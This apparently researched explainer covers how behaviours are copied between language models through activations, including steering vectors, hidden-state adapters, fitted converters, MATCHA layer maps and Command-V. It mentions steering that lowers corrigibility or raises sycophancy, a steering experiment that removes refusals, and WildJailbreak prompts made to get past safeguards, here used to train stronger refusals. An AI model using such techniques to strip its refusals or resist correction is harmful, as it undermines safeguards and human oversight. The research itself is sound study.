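# Copying behaviour between large language models through their activations

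## What it means to copy a behaviour through activations

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of text, which gives it a general command of language, and then post-train it to follow instructions, reason step by step or refuse harmful requests. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) point out that post-training is expensive and must be repeated for each new pre-trained model, even when an older model already behaves as developers want. That cost is the main practical reason researchers look for ways to copy a behaviour from one model into another.

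One way of doing it goes through the models' activations, the numbers a model computes on its way from a prompt to a prediction. Researchers run two models on the same prompts, record the activations of both, and fit a function that translates one model's numbers into the other's. With that function they carry an intervention that works in the first model over to the second. The donor is the model that has the behaviour, or the tool that brings it out, and the recipient is the model that receives it. (Papers often write "source" and "target".)

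### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector on its own. The layer adds its result to the vector it receives rather than replacing it. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it carries information from the bottom of the stack to the top. A hidden state is the vector the model holds for one token after a given layer. "Activation" is a looser and more common word for the same thing.

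After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. It computes the first token of its answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which is why many methods record or edit hidden states at that position.

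In Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta with 32 layers, each hidden state is a vector of 4,096 numbers. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, each has 3,072, so a vector from one model can't be added directly to a hidden state in the other. Even if the lengths matched, there is no reason to expect the 17th number, say, to represent the same thing in two models trained separately. Copying behaviour between them therefore requires a converter, a fitted function that turns one model's hidden states into the other's.

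### Steering vectors

The simplest intervention on hidden states is a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add during a run to change behaviour. An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), came from a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate: subtract the second hidden state from the first and keep the difference. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many pairs, which reduces the noise, and *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses their recipe. It takes one set of prompts that show the behaviour and one set that show its opposite, and computes

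v = (mean hidden state on the first set) − (mean hidden state on the second set).

During generation, every hidden state h at the chosen layer and token positions becomes

h' = h + αv,

where the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the behaviour is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. Two prompts with flattering answers give the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), whose mean is (4, 2). The same prompts with candid answers give (1, 2) and (1, 0), whose mean is (1, 1). The steering vector is v = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1). If a new prompt produces h = (2, 5), the model continues from h + v = (5, 6) with α = 1 and from h − v = (−1, 4) with α = −1. With α = 1, a different prompt's hidden state of (0, 1) shifts by the same amount, to (3, 2).

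Adding any sufficiently large vector to a model's activations will disturb the model, so a careful experiment also tries a control direction, which is a random or deliberately wrong vector of the same length. Here (−1, 3) would do, since it is as long as (3, 1) and at right angles to it. If the control makes the model as sycophantic as v does, the effect is not specific to v's direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of matched length as controls.

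Copying a behaviour within one model works unevenly. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from multiple-choice questions that ended in either the answer showing the behaviour or the opposite one, and tested each vector on 50 new questions. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting correction or change) raised the average probability of the answer showing that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, although it did change open-ended answers. When told that all meals should be dessert, the 7B model agreed enthusiastically if the vector was added and recommended a balanced diet if it was subtracted.

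Stronger steering can also make a model's answers less coherent. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a model's leaning towards a concept separately from its ability to write a coherent, relevant answer. As they raised α from zero, the leaning grew roughly in proportion and then levelled off, while coherence was highest near zero and declined from there. They hypothesise that a large push moves hidden states outside the region that the later layers learned to handle.

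The choice of recordings matters at least as much. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the hidden states used to build the steering vector. Across three models, steering succeeded 48% of the time on average when the vector came from the last token of a prompt asking for the behaviour, and 20% of the time when it came from an average over the tokens of an answer displaying the behaviour. So when a behaviour fails to transfer, the cause may be a poor converter or a vector that already worked poorly in the donor.

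Experiments have shown that a fixed direction can carry a behaviour. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts such as sentiment or truthfulness as directions in the space of their hidden states. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, do not assume that this holds for every concept, layer or model. Steering only needs approximately linear structure to be common enough for interventions to have predictable effects.

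### Adapters that edit hidden states

An adapter is a small trained module that changes the behaviour of a model whose own weights stay frozen. (Weights are the numbers that training sets, as opposed to hidden states, which the model computes afresh for each prompt.) Most adapters alter what the weights do. *ReFT* (2024) introduced a family that edits hidden states directly, at chosen layers and chosen token positions. One member of the family, DiReFT, replaces a hidden state h with

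I(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b).

In the formula, the matrix W₁ first reduces the hidden state h from thousands of numbers to r numbers, where r is typically between 4 and 32. The vector b shifts those r numbers. Then W₂ᵀ converts the result back to full size, and the model adds it to h. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b so that the model's predictions match example answers. With r = 8 and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each edited layer has about 65,500 trained numbers, compared with 4,096 in a steering vector.

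Unlike steering, this edit depends on the hidden state it changes, through the term W₁h. In two dimensions again, suppose r = 1, W₁ = (−1, 0), b = 4 and W₂ = (1, 0). For h = (2, 5), the measurement is −2 + 4 = 2, so the adapter adds (2, 0). For h = (0, 1) it adds (4, 0), and for h = (4, 1) it adds nothing. This adapter raises the first number to 4 whenever it is lower, which no single steering vector can do. If W₁ contains only zeros, the edit is W₂ᵀb for every input, so the adapter is a steering vector.

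The distinction is exact in theory, but the effects of trained adapters seem to vary with the input less than one would expect. LoRA, the most common kind of adapter, adds a small matrix to a model's weights, so its effect also depends on h. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined LoRA adapters on single layers and found that what they added to different tokens nearly always lay along one line. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) split each adapter's effect into its average over all inputs and the remainder that varies with the input, then ran 18 models with only one of the two. The average alone kept 85% of the adapter's gain on 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks. The remainder alone kept 61%, so the two overlap and neither is strictly necessary. They also trained one constant vector per layer from scratch,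 which reached a mean accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 for the unadapted models.

Ordinary steering vectors do not do as well as adapters. On nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or copying out the input, the trained constant vectors scored 0.68, while the best of three vectors extracted from recordings scored 0.17. An adapter's advantage over a steering vector therefore probably comes more from training than from its dependence on h. Gröger and colleagues did not run this decomposition on DiReFT, so applying the conclusion to that method is an extrapolation.

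### Four routes from one model to another

Copying through activations competes with three other routes.

Distillation trains the recipient (the "student") to reproduce the outputs of the donor (the "teacher"). It is the oldest of the four methods and needs the least from the donor, sometimes only its text. It also takes the most work, because it requires generating the donor's answers and then training the recipient on them. As *Circuit Distillation* (2025) notes, the recipient learns only from the donor's outputs and has to develop its own way of doing the task.

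The second route adds a difference in weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) takes the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning, scales it by a factor λ, and adds it to a model: θ_new = θ + λ(θ_after − θ_before). Lin and colleagues took the change that turned the base model Llama 3.0 8B into its instruction-following version and added it to the base model Llama 3.1 8B. This raised the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1. On MATH, a harder mathematics test, the score rose from 19.3 to only 29.9, compared with 50.3 for Meta's post-trained model. The method requires models whose weights correspond one to one and are close together. When the final checkpoint of the model OLMo 2 received the change from a late checkpoint, its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 65.5% to 77.1%, but the change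 from a much earlier checkpoint cut it to 19.6%.

A third option leaves the recipient's weights alone and corrects its logits. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, ran a large untuned model beside a small model in its tuned and untuned versions, and at each token computed

logits = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned).

With 7B models as the small pair, this method closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama 2 70B and its post-trained version. On arithmetic word problems it closed only about half of the gap, raising accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the post-trained model. All three models must run for every token, and they must share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes the need for a shared vocabulary by combining predictions byte by byte, and improved Llama 3.1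 8B with a pair of OLMo 2 models from another developer.

| Route | Access to the donor | Access to the recipient | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from outputs | Its answers, or its output probabilities | Weights, in order to train them | Nothing, if only text passes between them |
| Weight differences | Weights before and after training | Weights | Architecture, and closeness of the weights |
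| Logit differences | Logits of the tuned and untuned versions, at every token | Logits | Vocabulary, unless the method works on bytes |
| Activations | Hidden states on shared prompts, and the steering vector or adapter | Hidden states, both to read and to edit | No shapes, but a converter has to fit |

The activation route suits two models of different shapes when nobody wants to train the recipient. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who compare it with the weight and logit routes, need only forward passes on a small set of unlabelled prompts. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) observe that Command-V, a method for moving DiReFT adapters between models, can use stored recordings of the donor's activations in place of its weights. Switching the edit off restores the recipient exactly. However, the route requires more access to the recipient than a commercial interface normally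 gives. A customer who sees only text can distil from a closed model but cannot read or edit its hidden states, so in practice the method is limited to people working with open weights and the model's developers.

### What "copied" can mean

The weakest claim is that the recipient now shows the behaviour at all. To support it, an experimenter compares how the recipient behaves with the intervention, without it, and with a control direction. The experimenter also needs more than a few striking examples. Balasubramanian and colleagues count a capability as present only if a measured score stays well above a baseline, even when the wording of the prompts changes slightly.

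Even then, it may be unclear what was transferred. The recipient may already have had the ability but not tended to use it, in which case the donor supplied a cue rather than a skill. Gröger and colleagues think that most adaptation is of this kind. Their best evidence comes from checkpoints saved during the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B, which they tried to make write in 42 non-Latin scripts. Constant vectors mostly failed until pre-training had built the ability. After 9 billion tokens, they produced only 7 or 8 of the scripts, while a LoRA adapter produced at least 40. After 105 billion tokens, the constant vectors produced 38 to 41.

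A stronger claim is that the recipient shows the behaviour as often as the donor and in the same situations. Suppose a donor flatters users in 30% of conversations, only when the user has stated an opinion, and a recipient flatters users in 30% of conversations at random. The two models flatter equally often, but in different situations. In work on distillation, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) uses "fidelity" to mean how closely a student's predictions match its teacher's, and separates this from how well the student performs. The image classifiers it studied often differed a great deal from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. A benchmark score close to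 the donor's is therefore poor evidence that the recipient behaves like the donor. A better test compares the two models prompt by prompt, including prompts on which the donor does not show the behaviour.

The strongest claim is that the recipient produces the behaviour by the same internal process. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) distinguishes functional similarity, which concerns outputs, from representational similarity, which concerns activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed mathematically that either kind of similarity can occur without the other in simple linear networks. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, found that DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from the older GPT-2, keeps GPT-2's broad behaviour but reorganises or drops parts of the computation behind it.

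Copying through activations does not automatically establish the strongest claim, that the recipient produces the behaviour by the same steps as the source, even though the method works with the internal states of both models. A steering vector or adapter changes hidden states at certain layers, but the recipient's own later layers then process that change, and they may produce the same behaviour by quite different steps.

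## Recording two models on the same prompts and fitting a map between them

A converter has to be learned from pairs of hidden states that the two models computed for the same text. Collecting these pairs takes one pass through each model. The fitting is ordinary linear regression, except that there are usually far fewer pairs than numbers in a hidden state, and most of the choices researchers make are meant to deal with that shortage.

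### Recording the activation profiles

An activation profile is a table of a model's hidden states at one layer over a fixed set of prompts, with one row per prompt. Wang and colleagues ran 1,030 prompts from LIMA, a small and varied set of instructions, through each of their models and stored the hidden state of the last prompt token after every layer. The prompts include a question about how a minimum differs from an infimum and a request for an email inviting friends to a book club. For Llama 3.1 8B this gives 32 tables with 1,030 rows and 4,096 columns each. At two bytes per number, the tables take up about 270 megabytes in total, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for the model's weights.

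Keeping only the last token has two advantages. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the last position is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The two models may also split the same prompt into different tokens, so their fifth tokens may not correspond, but both have a last token. The drawback is that every example comes from just before the answer begins, so using the converter on tokens in the middle of an answer assumes that the same map holds there. Wang and colleagues don't need that assumption, because the adapters they move act once per answer, on the last prompt token.

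The prompts don't have to be related to the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used the same LIMA profiles for every behaviour they moved, so they had to profile each model only once. Balasubramanian and colleagues sometimes record on questions from the task they will test on, and some of their best settings use as few as 16 questions.

### Fitting the converters

Let X be the recipient's profile at some layer and Y the donor's profile at the matching layer. Row i of X and row i of Y come from the same prompt. The converter from recipient to donor is the matrix C that brings XC as close as possible to Y, meaning that it minimises the sum of the squared differences. Least squares has a direct solution in each direction:

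C(recipient → donor) = X†Y

C(donor → recipient) = Y†X

The symbol † denotes the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that don't have one. Hidden states are written as rows, so a recipient state h becomes hC in the donor's space.

Command-V needs both converters because the adapter it moves was trained on the donor's hidden states. The first converter takes the recipient's state into the donor's space. The adapter computes the change Δ it would make there, and the second converter brings that change back:

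h' = h + Δ(h · X†Y) · Y†X.

A steering vector is the same for every h, so moving one takes only the second converter.

Fitting the converters requires no gradient training. Wang and colleagues computed all the converters for two models, covering 14 to 18 pairs of layers, in an average of 6.35 seconds on a laptop processor. The converters are large, however. Between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two converters for a single pair of layers hold 25.2 million numbers, and those for 14 pairs hold 352.8 million, about a tenth as many as the 3B model itself. The adapters they transfer amount to less than 0.04% of a model's parameters.

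### A worked example

Take a recipient whose hidden states have three numbers, a donor whose hidden states have two, and two prompts. With one row per prompt, the profiles are

X = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 2, 0]] and Y = [[0, 1], [2, 0]].

The pseudoinverses are X† = [[1, 0], [0, ½], [0, 0]] and Y† = [[0, ½], [1, 0]]. Multiplying out gives the converters:

X†Y = [[0, 1], [1, 0], [0, 0]]

Y†X = [[0, 1, 0], [1, 0, 0]]

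The first converter moves the recipient's first number into the donor's second place and the recipient's second number into the donor's first place. It reproduces both examples exactly, turning (1, 0, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 2, 0) into (2, 0).

Suppose a new prompt gives the recipient the state (1, 1, 5). The converter turns it into (1, 1). It drops the 5 because the third number was zero on both profiling prompts, so the fit had no data on how to map it. Suppose the donor's intervention then produces a shift of (3, 0). The second converter turns that shift into (0, 3, 0). Adding this to the recipient's original state gives (1, 4, 5), and the recipient continues from there.

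The recipient keeps the 5, since only the change passes through the converters, but the adapter computed that change without it. If the third number recorded whether the user had stated an opinion, and the behaviour was flattering users who had, the copied adapter could not distinguish those users from others. A shift from the donor also cannot alter the third number, because everything the second converter produces is a combination of the recipient's recorded states.

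### Fewer prompts than dimensions

The real case is like the example. With 1,030 prompts, the recorded states span at most 1,030 directions, so the profile contains no information about at least 2,042 of the 3,072 dimensions in Llama 3.2 3B and at least 3,066 of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B.

A converter from the 3B model to the 8B model has 12.6 million entries, but the 8B profile has only 4.2 million numbers to match. If no recorded 3B state is a linear combination of the others, infinitely many converters fit the profile exactly. The pseudoinverse gives the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares, which maps every direction orthogonal to the recorded 3B states to zero.

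A perfect fit on the profile is therefore no evidence that the two models correspond. Shuffling the rows of Y would pair each prompt's recipient state with the donor's state for a different prompt, and least squares would still fit exactly. Testing whether the converter has captured any correspondence requires prompts that were left out of the fit.

How much the missing directions matter depends on where hidden states lie. If they were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, a new state would keep about a quarter of its squared length on average. In practice, the part that matters for a behaviour seems to be much more concentrated. Balasubramanian and colleagues computed the difference between hidden states with and without a reasoning behaviour for each question. These differences had an effective rank of only about 4 to 12, in models whose hidden states have at least 1,024 dimensions.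 A few hundred prompts could plausibly cover so few directions.

A random control direction in the 8B model has no such concentration. Three quarters of its squared length falls outside the profile, so it loses about half its length before the conversion begins. If an experimenter converts a real steering vector and a random one and adds both without rescaling, the random one may have a weaker effect just because it is shorter. Rescaling the control to match the converted steering vector's length in the recipient makes the comparison fair.

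Directions in which the prompts caused only slight variation can produce larger errors than directions they missed, because the pseudoinverse divides by the amount of variation. If the recorded states vary by 0.01 along some direction, and the donor's states happen to vary by 1 alongside them, the converter multiplies that direction by 100. A new prompt that shifts the state by 0.5 along that direction then produces an error of up to 50.

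Something like this probably explains a result from Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They refitted Command-V's converters for many pairs of models and tested them on new prompts. The mean squared error was 0.081 from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B, close to the 0.064 to 0.073 of several maps trained by gradient descent. The error was 508 from Llama 3.2 1B to Google's Gemma 2 2B, compared with 7.8 for their own method.

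One remedy is to record more prompts, since each requires only a forward pass. With more than 4,096 prompts, the map would no longer automatically fit the recordings exactly. The other remedy is to restrict the map.

### Affine, ridge, orthogonal and low-rank maps

An affine map adds a constant b, so the donor's state is hC + b. Plain least squares has no constant and must map zero to zero, which distorts the fit when one model's states are far from zero. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, and on three prompts the recipient's values are 1, 2 and 3 while the donor's are 11, 12 and 13. The affine fit is exact, with C = 1 and b = 10. Without the constant, the best C is about 5.3. A steering vector is a difference between two states, so the constant cancels when the vector is converted, but omitting it from the fit would still turn a shift of 1 into a shift of about 5.3 when it should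 stay 1. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) used affine maps between the final hidden states of independently trained models and found that they preserved performance on classification and, in some cases, on text generation.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries, with a strength λ:

C = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Along a direction where the recorded states have size s, the pseudoinverse multiplies by 1/s and ridge regression multiplies by s/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, ridge regression lowers the factor from 100 to about 0.01 when s = 0.01, but only from 0.1 to 0.099 when s = 10. It therefore suppresses the directions with small s, which the pseudoinverse would greatly amplify, and barely changes those with large s. Directions missing from the recorded states still map to zero.

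An orthogonal map can rotate or reflect the states but not stretch them. If the hidden sizes match, the best one is UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along separate axes, and another rotation. The reverse converter is then the transpose, so converting a state and then converting it back recovers the original. But the restriction is severe. In the worked example an orthogonal map fits perfectly because the paired states happen to have equal lengths. If the donor's first state were (0, 3) rather than (0, 1), a least-squares map would triple the number, and the orthogonal map would miss by 2. An orthogonal map between models of equal size also cannot send unexercised directions to zero, and the prompts don't determine where it sends them instead.

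Balasubramanian and colleagues restrict the map in a different way. They apply a singular value decomposition to each profile separately and keep only the k directions along which that model's states are largest. With V_D and V_R as the matrices holding those directions for the donor and the recipient, they project both profiles down to k numbers per prompt and solve least squares between the small versions:

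W = (Y V_D)† (X V_R).

The map turns a donor vector v into the recipient vector v V_D W V_Rᵀ. V_D reduces v to k numbers, W translates them into the recipient's k coordinates, and V_Rᵀ expands those to a full recipient vector. W has only k × k entries, so with k = 128 the fitted part has 16,384 entries instead of 12.6 million.

Applied to the worked example, the variants give these results:

| Variant | The state (1, 1, 5) becomes | The donor shift (3, 0) becomes |
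|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (1, 1) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Affine | (0.8, 0.6) | (−1.2, 2.4, 0) |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.8, 0.5) | (0, 2.4, 0) |
| Orthogonal | (1, 1) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Low rank, k = 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |

All five lose the 5. The affine row looks odd because fitting a constant uses up one of the two prompts, leaving a single direction to learn from. The low-rank map keeps the stronger correspondence and drops the weaker one, so a donor shift of (0, 3) would disappear. The same could happen in full-size models if a behaviour depends on a direction along which hidden states vary little on ordinary prompts.

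The best value of k is hard to choose. With 512 questions, Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the map's error fell as k rose to about 128 and then grew, which they interpreted as overfitting. They don't clearly say whether they measured the error on the questions used to fit the map, but the rise suggests that they used others, since a larger k could only reduce the error on the fitted questions. At k = 1 or k = 4, using more than about 64 questions did not reduce the error further, because such a small map can't capture finer detail.

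Yet the values of k that gave the best reasoning scores follow no such pattern. For one behaviour moved from Qwen1.5 7B to Qwen1.5 14B, the best k was 4 on one mathematics test, 128 on a second and 512 on a third. Some of that spread is probably noise, because Wang and colleagues chose k separately for each test on a small development set. They used only plain least squares and suggest that more elaborate converters, including non-linear ones, might do better.

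### Which layer corresponds to which

Everything so far assumes that the experimenter knows which donor layer corresponds to which recipient layer. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so the experimenter can't simply pair layers with the same number.

Command-V pairs layers by relative depth. Donor layer l goes with recipient layer l × (recipient's layers ÷ donor's layers), rounded down. From the 3B model to the 8B model, donor layer 14 goes with recipient layer 16, and donor layer 10 with recipient layer 11. Balasubramanian and colleagues apply the same rule from the recipient's side, finding a donor layer for each recipient layer, because they edit every layer of the recipient. When the recipient is deeper than the donor, some neighbouring layers share a donor layer. For example, layers 8 and 9 of the 8B model both take their vector from layer 7 of the 3B model. The rule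 relies on earlier evidence that layers at the same relative depth have roughly similar functions.

An alternative is to fit converters for every possible pair of layers and keep those with the lowest error. Wang and colleagues tried this between the 8B and 3B Llama models, using the error of a one-way conversion, the error of a round trip, and the two combined. The selected pairs nearly always used the earliest recipient layers available, and behaviours did not transfer well through them. They argue that later layers are inherently harder to reconstruct, so selecting for low error favours early layers regardless of what they do.

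Scale probably adds to the problem. If the hidden states at one layer are ten times as large as those at another, the same relative error gives a mean squared error a hundred times larger. Dividing the error by each layer's variance would correct for this but wouldn't make the later layers easier to predict.

### Learning the layer map with MATCHA

Sudakov and colleagues' method, MATCHA, learns from prompts how much each layer of one model should contribute to reconstructing each layer of the other, instead of assuming that each layer has a single partner. The paper's main test covers only reconstruction, not the transfer of behaviour. The map takes hidden states from an input model and tries to predict those of an output model. For each prompt, it receives the last token's hidden state at every layer of the input model.

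The map has two factors. The layer map decides which input layers to mix, and it works by cross-attention, a version of the attention step in which one set of items draws information from another. Each output layer has a query, a vector that training sets once and for all. Each input layer has a key, which the method computes from that layer's hidden state on the current prompt. The match between a query and a key determines a weight:

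α = softmax(QKᵀ/√d),

where Q holds the queries, K the keys, and d is their length. The table α has one row for each output layer and one column for each input layer, and the weights in a row add up to 1. Suppose three input layers hold the states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2), and the row for some output layer is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The mixture is then (0.8, 1.1). Pairing by relative depth amounts to a row such as (0, 1, 0), which would give (0, 1).

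The feature map then converts the mixture from the input model's space to the output model's. It multiplies the mixture by one matrix, shared by all layers, and adds a correction from a small two-layer network, which makes the conversion nonlinear. Training adjusts both factors together to minimise the squared error, after rescaling each layer by its own mean and standard deviation so that layers with large values don't dominate the error.

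Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA on LIMA prompts for seven models: three from the Llama family, three from Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 2B. That makes 42 ordered pairs, each with its own map. They then took LIMA's 300 test prompts, predicted the output model's hidden states for each, and checked whether the nearest set of real hidden states belonged to the same prompt. Random guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time. The share of successes was as follows:

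| Map | Equal depth (6 pairs) | Deeper to shallower (18 pairs) | Shallower to deeper (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Relative depth with MATCHA's feature map | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Layers weighted by similarity | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Command-V's converters | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| Optimal transport | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.037 |

The paper labels the first column "comparable size", but groups the pairs by number of layers. The six pairs come from three models that each have 28 layers but range from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

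The second row uses MATCHA's training procedure and feature map but pairs the layers by relative depth, and it reaches 0.727 at equal depth. So nearly two thirds of the improvement over Command-V, from 0.541 to 0.833, comes from a better conversion between the two spaces, and the rest comes from learning how to match the layers. Mixing layers does not help in itself. The third row mixes them with fixed weights, taken from a standard measure of how similar two layers' activations are, and does worse than one-to-one pairing.

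The averages also obscure how well plain least squares can work between closely related models. Command-V's converters had the best score on 7 of the 42 pairs. They found the right prompt 90% of the time when mapping from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B, but only 38% of the time from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Gemma 2 2B. MATCHA's advantage over relative depth was largest between models from different families.

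The learned layer maps partly support the relative-depth rule. Most of the weight lies near the line the rule predicts, and deeper output layers correspond to deeper input layers. However, each output layer draws on a band of neighbouring input layers. When the models differ in depth, the band bends away from the line around the middle of the network. The maps involving Gemma are less orderly, and Gemma's scores are also lower.

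Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence is inherently many-to-many, because retrieval became much worse when they kept only the strongest input layer in each row. But that test put the single-layer version at a disadvantage, because the map had been trained to use many layers. Neighbouring layers also hold similar hidden states, since each layer only adds to the running sum, so weights spread across a band of layers may partly reflect redundancy. A fairer comparison is with matching layers by relative depth, which was trained on single layers from the start. The gap in that comparison is about 0.1.

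They also suggest that the correspondence changes with the prompt, since two versions of MATCHA whose layer weights did not depend on the input did worse. But when they averaged the trained layer map over prompts and kept it fixed, it had the lowest reconstruction error on 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the full method. On some other pairs the fixed map failed badly, and its results differed greatly between training runs. From Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5 7B its average error was 3.7, compared with 1.1 to 1.3 for other trained variants. An input-dependent map may therefore be more reliable even if the underlying correspondence varies little between prompts.

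### Whether better reconstruction means better transfer

Reconstruction error sums over all directions, but a behaviour may depend on only a few. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first varies by hundreds from prompt to prompt, and the second varies by about 1 and carries the behaviour. A map that predicts the first number exactly and always predicts the average for the second has a squared error of about 1. A map that is off by 2 on the first number and exact on the second has a squared error of 4, even though it is the map that would copy the behaviour.

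Different measures of reconstruction can rank the same maps differently. From Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B, Command-V's converters had a mean squared error of 0.516, and the optimal-transport map had 0.145. But Command-V's converters identified the right prompt 90% of the time, compared with 6% for the optimal-transport map. A map that predicts something close to the average state for every prompt can have a modest error even though its output carries almost no information about which prompt it was given.

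MATCHA's learned layers make less difference closer to the model's outputs. Sudakov and colleagues also compared prompts after turning the hidden states into next-token predictions. On this score, which also runs from 0 to 1, MATCHA reached 0.455 at equal depth, relative depth with the same feature map reached 0.447, and Command-V's converters reached 0.316. The better feature map still clearly improves the score, but learning the layers adds less than 0.01.

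Tests with actual tools give mixed evidence on whether maps that reconstruct activations better also transfer tools better. Sudakov and colleagues transferred a probe (a simple classifier that reads hidden states) trained to detect wrong answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.683 through MATCHA and 0.589 through Command-V's converters at equal depth, in line with their retrieval scores. But it scored 0.642 through the optimal-transport map, which had found the right prompt only 3% of the time. In their one steering experiment, which removed refusals, MATCHA again came first and relative depth second. The best map for reconstruction was therefore also the best for transfer, but the two rankings differed below first place. Wang and colleagues' search for low-error layers and the scattered best values of k in Balasubramanian and colleagues' experiments are consistent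 with this.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* raises a harder objection, because it tried the affine map at different layers and found that performance held up only in the final one or two. It concludes that models are linearly compatible near their outputs, where both must represent much the same predictions, and that this compatibility is not evidence of shared reasoning. MATCHA's retrieval scores, which cover all layers, don't refute this, because telling 300 varied prompts apart takes only coarse information about their topic and form. Two models could share that information in their middle layers and still compute their answers quite differently.

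Retrieval and reconstruction tests also use hidden states recorded without any intervention. A steering vector or adapter may push the recipient into states unlike any in the profile. Error on ordinary prompts can rule out a converter that fails badly, like the one with an error of 508, but choosing among the rest requires running the recipient with the intervention and measuring its behaviour.

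## Moving a trained adapter from one model to another

One way to run that test is to apply a donor's working adapter inside a recipient that has not been trained for the task. Wang and colleagues did this with Command-V, released as a preprint in June 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

Every other layer of each donor has a trained DiReFT adapter with r = 8, which first reduces the hidden state to eight numbers. Llama 3.2 3B therefore has 14 adapters, with about 690,000 trained parameters in total.

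### How Command-V applies the adapter

With the converters in place, the recipient processes a new prompt normally up to the first paired layer. There, Command-V converts the hidden state of the last prompt token into the donor's space, computes the change the donor's adapter would make, converts that change back and adds it to the original state. It repeats these steps at each later paired layer, starting from a state that already includes the earlier edits. Command-V makes no further edits once the recipient begins to write, but the existing ones can still affect the whole answer, because the recipient computes its first word from the edited state and uses that position again, through attention, for every later word.

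Everything Command-V adds is linear apart from the constant b, so the converters and the adapter can collapse into one small module. Let P be the converter from recipient to donor and Q the converter back, with hidden states written as rows. The change to a recipient state h is

(hPW₁ᵀ + b)W₂Q.

PW₁ᵀ has eight columns and W₂Q has eight rows, so this is a DiReFT adapter with r = 8 for the recipient. In the earlier toy models, the adapter set the donor's first number to 4, and the converters matched the donor's first number with the recipient's second. Multiplying out gives PW₁ᵀ = (0, −1, 0)ᵀ and W₂Q = (0, 1, 0), which is an adapter that sets the recipient's second number to 4. It turns (1, 1, 5) into (1, 4, 5), the same result as converting step by step.

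For the pair of Llama models, multiplying the matrices in advance would replace the 352.8 million numbers in the converters with about 920,000. Wang and colleagues keep the converters separate, which takes more memory but hardly slows the model down. They estimate that the converters add millions of arithmetic operations in total, compared with billions per token for the model itself.

Moving an adapter mainly saves training time. Training one adapter took up to 22 hours on a data-centre graphics processor for the refusal data and around 12 hours for the reasoning data, while computing the converters took about 6 seconds on a laptop. Somebody still has to train the first adapter, so the saving begins with the second model.

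### Stronger refusals

For the first behaviour, Wang and colleagues used WildJailbreak, a dataset of prompts that place requests in invented scenarios to get past a model's safeguards. They trained adapters on 10,000 of these prompts, some harmful and some that only look harmful, and tested them on 2,000 new harmful ones. A classifier called Llama Guard 3 labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and the attack success rate is the share labelled unsafe. The researchers also checked by hand how often each model refused 221 harmless prompts written in the same style, such as prompts set in a parallel world where every action is legal.

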